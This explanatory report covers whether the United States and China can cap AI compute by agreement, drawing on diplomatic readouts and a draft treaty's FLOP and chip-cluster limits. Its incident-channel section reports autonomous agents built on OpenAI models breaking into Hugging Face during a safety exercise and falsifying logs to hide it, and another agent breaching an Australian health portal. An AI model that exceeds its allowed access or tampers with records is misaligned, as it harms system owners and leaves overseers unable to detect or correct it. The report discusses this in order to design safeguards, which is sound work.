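# Whether the United States and China can limit AI compute by agreement, and what governments can do to coordinate AI development

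## Why compute is the thing governments might limit

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Most of those chips are in the United States, with China a distant second. The two governments are rivals, and both treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. Some researchers nonetheless want them to agree on a limit, because they think AI could become too dangerous for any country to build at full speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the more detailed plans. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of AI training and track chips to check compliance. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit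 that wants to stop superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

AI development needs compute, algorithms, data and talented people. The plan targets chips because compute is the only one of these that is easy to find and count.

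### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI model is a long list of numbers called weights, and a leading model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer runs a user's request through the weights to produce an answer, without changing them. Both training and inference consist of vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions, and an AI chip is a processor that performs many of them at once.

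Training and inference can run on the same chips, so a company has to divide its chips between them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute for inference. Companies can move chips between the two, so a government that wanted to limit only training would have to know how many chips there are and what they are used for.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is now the common reference point, can perform about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds. This overstates the performance of chips with slow memory or poor software,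 because they fall further short of their peak speeds in practice.

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, illustrates the calculation. According to leaked data reported by Transformer, OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H100. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. But chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, and at a third of peak speed the total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the usual estimate for GPT-4.

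Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 25 times as much compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware and models, estimates that it used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI separately estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Newer models may have used more, but developers seldom publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from limited information. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comment that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate that the model took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

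These totals also cover only the final training run and omit the experiments that precede it. GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. And a run that was enormous in 2023 is now routine. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

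### Chips against algorithms, data and talent

Algorithms are hard to control because a researcher can carry one to a new employer in her head or publish it, and nobody can then take it back. Data is easy to copy. Talented people change jobs and countries, and much of what they do at an AI company looks like ordinary software work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an early report, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for control, which leaves the hardware.

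A chip, by contrast, is in one place at a time. It is also expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a project with 100,000 of them needs about 100 megawatts before cooling and would be hard to hide.

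A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of how much outsiders can learn about such sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows its construction on satellite images from the clearing of the land in October 2023. It infers that buildings were operating from the coloured smear that spinning cooling fans leave on an image and, in one case, from the cars out front. It estimates the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion by August 2026. Analysts can count cooling towers on the images but can't see what the chips compute. The estimates also depend on company disclosures, assumptions about which chips Huawei installed, and a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the server racks.

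Chips also become outdated. Epoch AI puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. A limit on new chips would therefore start to restrict frontier training within a few years, even if existing chips stayed in place. It would not be enough by itself, because developers can train on fewer chips for longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that longer training runs account for about a third of the past growth in training compute.

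The harder problem is that better algorithms and data quickly raise the capability a developer can get from a given number of FLOP, as Scher and colleagues point out. Their plan therefore restricts some AI research, but this again requires controlling ideas, which is difficult. For example, Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that publishes the yearly AI Index, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (another word for weights), thanks largely to careful selection of training data.

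Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws a different lesson in *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter export controls. In its view, better algorithms multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, because researchers discover them through experiments that use a lot of compute. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of chips, but the mechanism is plausible. One difficulty for the argument is that the best Chinese models trail American ones by perhaps several months, although Chinese developers have far less compute. Anthropic credits Chinese talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Whatever the right mix of explanations, a compute limit would probably slow progress without capping what models can do.

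### The supply chain

The last reason to pick compute is that very few companies make it. The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the finest patterns. The United States and its allies keep EUV machines out of China, where chipmakers rely on an older generation of machines that use deep ultraviolet light.

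TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, although it is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, gets finer detail from its older machines by printing the same layer in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. With this method, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

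A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in one package. China is weakest in HBM. Its main producer, CXMT, was making very little at the start of 2026, and Chinese firms have relied on a stockpile of more than 10 million foreign stacks, built up before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

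Chip design is mostly an American business. Nvidia's designs supply over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. Huawei leads in China, where Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also designers. The supply chain ends at data centres, and the United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. Ownership of compute is more informative than the number of buildings. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

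So no country controls the whole supply chain. Registering new chips as they leave the factory would require Taiwan's cooperation at least as much as China's. The exception is the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. Foreign governments have no role in that part of the chain, so they would have to count those chips some other way.

### How much compute each country has

In the newest estimate of national shares, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to calculate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. In May 2025, Epoch AI had added up known clusters of AI chips and found about three quarters of the compute in the United States and 15% in China. The two methods differ too much to conclude from these figures that China's share fell. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the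 Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because coverage is incomplete and China discloses little.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China's share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. It used two methods, one based on allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on evidence of their resale inside China, and the results overlap substantially. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. That is around 12% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI gives for the world. China's share would be about 10% at the low end of the smuggling range and about 17% at the high end, though these percentages are rough because they combine two datasets. Chinese firms also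 rent chips in other countries over the internet, and a count by location misses those chips.

China's own production is much smaller than its share of the stock would suggest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Each is less powerful than an H100, so the total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is under 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% within the uncertainty range. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year.

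Even Huawei's 880,000 depends a good deal on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and described that as double the highest public estimates. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had already put the figure at 805,000, and Epoch AI later settled on 800,000, so the assumption was less generous than it sounded. Forecasts of Chinese output should therefore be treated with some caution, and these figures also leave out Chinese designers other than Huawei. Still, errors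 of this size do not close the gap. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

An agreement that set the same ceiling on each country's stock of chips would constrain the United States long before it constrained China, because the United States has far more chips.

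### Three routes to coordination

The governments of the United States and China, perhaps with others, could coordinate on AI by agreeing to limits and some means of checking them, either in a treaty or in something looser. Only governments can offer each other inspections of data centres on their territory, or bring in the other countries in the supply chain.

It could also come about through an agreement between labs, in which frontier companies promise one another to slow down, pause, or meet common safety conditions. They can do this without waiting for diplomats. But they can bind only their own conduct, and as of May 2026 most of the world's compute probably did not go to the top frontier labs, according to Epoch AI.

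A government can also act alone, by regulating the labs on its own soil or by using export controls to decide which chips its companies may sell abroad. The United States has changed its export controls more than once, and in January 2026 it opened a licensing route for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). China has reportedly approved imports of foreign chips only selectively. Acting alone is quick, but the other country can keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused its own AI development without an agreement, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

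## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed to limit compute or to slow AI development in any other way. Between May 2024 and November 2026 they agreed to hold talks, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. They have signed no treaty on these commitments. Most appear only in readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting, and the newest comes from a television interview.

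### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit in San Francisco. Officials discussed AI's risks, global governance and each side's other concerns, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese account. They committed only to more talks.

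Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese and Western accounts agree on this. The commitment is narrow because it covers only that decision, which neither government is known to have wanted to give to a machine. It does not cover earlier steps, such as using software to analyze radar and satellite data and warn a president of incoming missiles. The leaders also did not say how either country would check that the other was complying.

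After President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the second round of AI talks never reached the agenda, and the dialogue lapsed for more than a year. Fudan University notes that some observers had taken the Lima statement as a sign that the talks could move on to other strategic questions.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to start talking about AI again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this on CNBC during the visit. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments, as reported in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Neither government gave a full agenda.

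Bessent and Guo described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, meaning criminals and terrorists. This was a current concern because Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. Guo spoke about developing and governing AI for the good of humanity and did not mention a protocol. Fudan University points out that Bessent's version steers the talks away from rivalry between the two states and towards a threat they share. This makes agreement easier but less relevant to a compute limit, because the two governments could cooperate fully against criminals without either giving up any chips.

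The White House's fact sheet on the wider summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase China also used. Liu (2026) compared the two readouts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that the governments meant different things by it. The American side was advertising deals, while the Chinese side was promoting a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which also describes the AI talks.

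### The Washington summit, September 2026

In July, Reuters reported that the United States and China planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first under Trump. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the exchanges had been candid and constructive, though official media usually describe talks this way. Three days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

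The US administration, however, described the talks it had scheduled for November as the inaugural session, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Three different meetings, including Geneva, have now been counted as the first. The link to trade may matter more than the numbering. Bessent is the main American voice on both trade and AI, and a breakdown over tariffs or chips could easily end the AI talks too.

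Xi's visit ended on 26 September. The two governments said they would set up a communication mechanism for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in November. China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

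The two sides have used different names for their planned dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Two days after the summit, however, Guo called it "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He also repeated China's position that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, but Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

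Neither government promised any limits. Trump told reporters on the day Xi left that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the summit may have achieved nearly as much as the current relationship allows. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he reasoned that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

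### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

The most specific official description of the dialogue so far comes from the American side, in a speech Bessent gave on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises it. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He also expected them to set up a direct channel through which either could promptly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models.

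The item on testing may be the most useful. If American and Chinese officials compared how they test whether a model can, for example, hack into a bank, they might start to agree on which models are dangerous, which they would need to do before agreeing to restrict them. But Bessent was only describing what one government expects, and using the same test would not oblige either country to withhold a model that fails it. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

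Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne published the Reuters report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

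No written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, wrote that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". As Xinhua reported it, this was a proposal about all AI and did not mention the military. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports it alongside Bessent's version. The Chinese readout also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The United States had not yet published a readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

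The year's most concrete commitment on military AI rests on Bessent's account of a conversation. His account may well be accurate, but a government that wanted to hold China to the agreement would have no text to cite.

Bessent's wording is also loose. The first half covers every military decision, the second covers only "major" actions, and he did not define human involvement. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine-generated target list is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans. He said that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. The United States has similar ambitions, and on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans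 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, The Epoch Times). Bessent's account does not clearly rule out either effort.

The Shenzhen agreement would cover far more than the Lima statement, since most military decisions do not involve nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in form, because only one side has described it.

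Trump made broader claims, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not say what the regulations would require, and he ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The experts VOA interviewed expected it around the time of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance it. As of late November, however, neither government appears to have announced that a session had taken place. The commitment to an incident channel may also have weakened. Bessent had said the two sides had agreed to establish one, but after Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported only an agreement in principle to explore one, with its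 scope and operation still unclear.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. American officials had planned for this since at least the summer, when Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that they were cutting back the rest of the summit's agenda. The known topics for Miami are tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. Relations may also be worse than they appeared at the Shenzhen meeting, since the United States tightened its chip controls three days before it and China threatened countermeasures.

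### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the only part of this record that could become a working institution fairly soon. Its main purpose is to prevent misunderstandings. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escapes from a test at an American lab and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. The hospital might think this was an American attack. A quick message from the US government could explain what happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agent.

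Something close to the first half of this story happened in July 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

Whether the United States would have had to notify China of the July break-in depends on what triggers notification, and the experts whom VOA interviewed expect different triggers. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The July break-in clearly qualifies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents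 that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The break-in might well not be serious enough to qualify under that standard.

The July case favours a low threshold for notices. Agents that can break into Hugging Face can probably break into less well-defended targets, and a warning is most useful while the agents are still running. With a high threshold, the warning tends to arrive after the damage. A notice would also have been useful to China, because Chinese developers distribute many of their models through Hugging Face and would have wanted to check their files for tampering. Governments will still be tempted to set a high threshold, because a low one would require them to send many notices, each telling a rival about an embarrassing failure.

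Such a channel would handle accidents more easily than deliberate attacks that use AI. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes between the two. A government has good reason to report an accident, since silence might invite retaliation. It would not report an attack that it had ordered, although it could warn of one by criminals. The recipient could not simply trust a report of an accident, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it one. Technical evidence would help, but the agents in July tampered with the records that an investigator would want.

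The people who read these notices would therefore need to understand them. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work in the two countries' existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They could handle most incidents directly with their counterparts. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The staff would need an agreed way to escalate such an incident at any hour, and probably a link to the military crisis line that the two governments discussed in September.

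None of this works unless the government hears about the incident. Triolo argues that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without such a requirement, officials learn of an incident only if the company chooses to tell them or the press reports it. Companies have reason to keep quiet about failures that could bring lawsuits or delay a product. If only one country required reporting, its government would send most of the notices and receive few, which it would probably not tolerate for long.

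Even under a strict reporting duty, a company can report only what it has noticed. Agents that falsify logs, as those in July tried to do, could delay or prevent discovery. Labs would also have to be required to monitor their agents closely enough to notice when they leave a test.

A channel between the United States and China also leaves out other countries. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The channel is meant for incidents like this, in which an American company's agent gets into a foreign government's system, but Australia would not be part of it.

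Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of high tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. A full account of the July break-in would reveal a lot to Chinese officials about what OpenAI's models can do and how its containment failed, and Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead. A useful warning could be much shorter. It could include the names of the affected systems, whether the agents were still running and how to block them, without describing the model.

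## What an agreement would cap

Nothing the United States and China have agreed so far limits what either country may build. An agreement that did would have to specify a quantity and set a limit on it. Researchers have suggested limiting the size of training runs, the concentration of chips, the production of new chips, the use of chips for inference, research into algorithms, and the deployment of models above some level of capability. Each limit leaves gaps that the others partly fill, so the most complete draft, by Scher and colleagues, combines most of them.

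MIRI's proposed limits are strict because it considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). Readers who think the danger is much smaller will find some of the limits excessive, but a milder agreement would need many of the same parts.

### The size of a training run

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller runs do not. The ban would have stopped every recent frontier model whose training compute is known. GPT-4 used about 20 times the limit, Grok 4 about 500 times, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its low training cost, used about 4 times.

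Under the draft, developers could keep the models they already have, and people could go on running them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit, and many of them are free to download, so no treaty could recall them. The draft bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP, which is meant to stop developers from turning an old model into a much better one.

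To get permission for a mid-sized run, a developer would give a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. OpenAI would therefore need a Chinese inspector's signature for a run one two-thousandth the size of GPT-4's. The Technical Body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

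Other proposals are much more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which specify thresholds. One is the MIRI draft. Another bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the remaining two ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a run that used twice as much compute as Grok 4's.

The thousandfold range exists mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a dangerous model. Given this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues chose a low limit in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, because they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but they use FLOP because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can reliably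 predict a model's abilities.

The usual objection is that developers can build a strong model without a large run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques for doing this, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute for inference. The MIRI draft's post-training limit covers fine-tuning, but it applies to each run separately. Unless the detailed rules added successive runs together, a developer could get around the limit with a series of runs, each just below 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors in a monitored facility would probably notice the series and refuse it.

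Counting FLOP takes care because chips can train a model with numbers of different lengths. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, and could argue that these operations don't count. The MIRI draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

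### Chips in one place

Inspectors can't count the FLOP in a run they don't know about, so the draft also limits where chips may be. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they have a very fast connection or work together on a task.

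The 16-chip limit fits the FLOP limits fairly well. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, which gives about a week and two years. Under either set of assumptions, a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and a secret run on 16 chips would take too long to be attractive.

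The post-training limit is easier to break. Sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in six months under the slower assumptions and in about ten weeks under the faster ones. So a group with around $500,000 for hardware and a downloaded frontier model could do a banned run on a cluster that inspectors have no right to monitor.

Several small clusters could also share a larger training run. Ten clusters of 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The draft prohibits this, but the authorities would have to detect it. Scher and colleagues expect a 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce, and they chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder.

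Large data centres are easy to find, but at the slower speed, one with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Monthly visits would be useless, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. These are the peak speeds of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Such a cap gives other countries time to respond, because at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, even a cluster running constantly at full speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. But the same cluster could repeat GPT-4's training run in 23 days, so a speed cap does little to prevent the training of models that size.

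### New chips

Under the draft, the Technical Body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Any factory whose chips it could not track would have to stop making them. The agreement's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The limit would allow enough production to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not enough for a country to build up a large reserve and then leave the agreement. Only two of the eight proposals would cap production.

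A production cap does not limit the chips that already exist. If the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents ran at the useful speed above, they would together perform 10²⁴ FLOP every two and a half minutes.

Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips. A country that wanted to break the agreement would then have to rebuild its chip industry, which might take a decade or more, and others could intervene in the meantime. The researchers decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI models and because they think monitoring can work. They admit that keeping the chips might leave too little time to stop a country that openly abandons the agreement and starts training.

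### How better algorithms weaken the limits

A fixed FLOP limit allows better models every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold a year. If this continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years' time would match a run 27 times as large, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with today's algorithms. The resulting model would be considerably better than GPT-4, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with less than 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and with older, less efficient algorithms.

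The threefold rate is a rough historical average, and the true rate could plausibly be twofold or fivefold. The table shows how much the difference matters.

| Improvement per year | Worth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run after three years | Years until it is worth GPT-4's compute | Years until it is worth Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 | 5.7 |
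| Fivefold | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another invention of that size, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that previously needed 7.2 × 10²⁴, more than a third of GPT-4's training compute, and the two governments might have little warning.

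Lowering the limits as algorithms improve would mean lowering the limit on unmonitored chips too. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. No limit on data centres would help if someone discovered how to build superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, because a single H100 could do that much computation in three days.

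### Research into algorithms

The draft therefore also restricts research, though Scher and colleagues concede that this is normally a bad idea. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered chips, and better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

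If the restrictions worked, the threefold rate would fall and the FLOP limits would last much longer. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions could be enforced because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Most would obey the law, and governments could interview them and track where they work.

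But a small group can use ordinary computers to look for a new approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues accept that this would be hard to detect. The boundary of the ban is also unclear. A researcher improving a model that reads X-rays may find a training method that works equally well for chatbots. The ban on more efficient chips has a similar problem, because these chips would also make permitted uses of AI cheaper.

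The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, but the other limits need something like it. Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that a FLOP limit alone would not pause AI development. Governments could leave research unrestricted if they wanted only to slow AI down, but not if they wanted to prevent superintelligence.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

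The FLOP limits also assume that a model gets most of its ability from one very large training run, which is less true than it used to be. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through long problems. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), such extra training can greatly improve performance with very little compute. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training may therefore allow large gains.

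Reinforcement learning also weakens the limit on clusters. Ordinary training needs fast connections because chips must exchange updates constantly. In reinforcement learning, chips can spend much of their time generating attempts separately and exchange updates less often, so the work is easier to spread across scattered clusters than ordinary training is.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because generating an attempt is inference. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training. But a developer could have a model solve a million problems, describe this as ordinary use, and later train on the best solutions. The later training run might be small, even though most of the useful work went into generating the solutions.

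Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or try many solutions at once. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, but the paper shows a case in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. *Beyond Training* compared the laws and other instruments that use training thresholds and found that none imposes any duty on inference.

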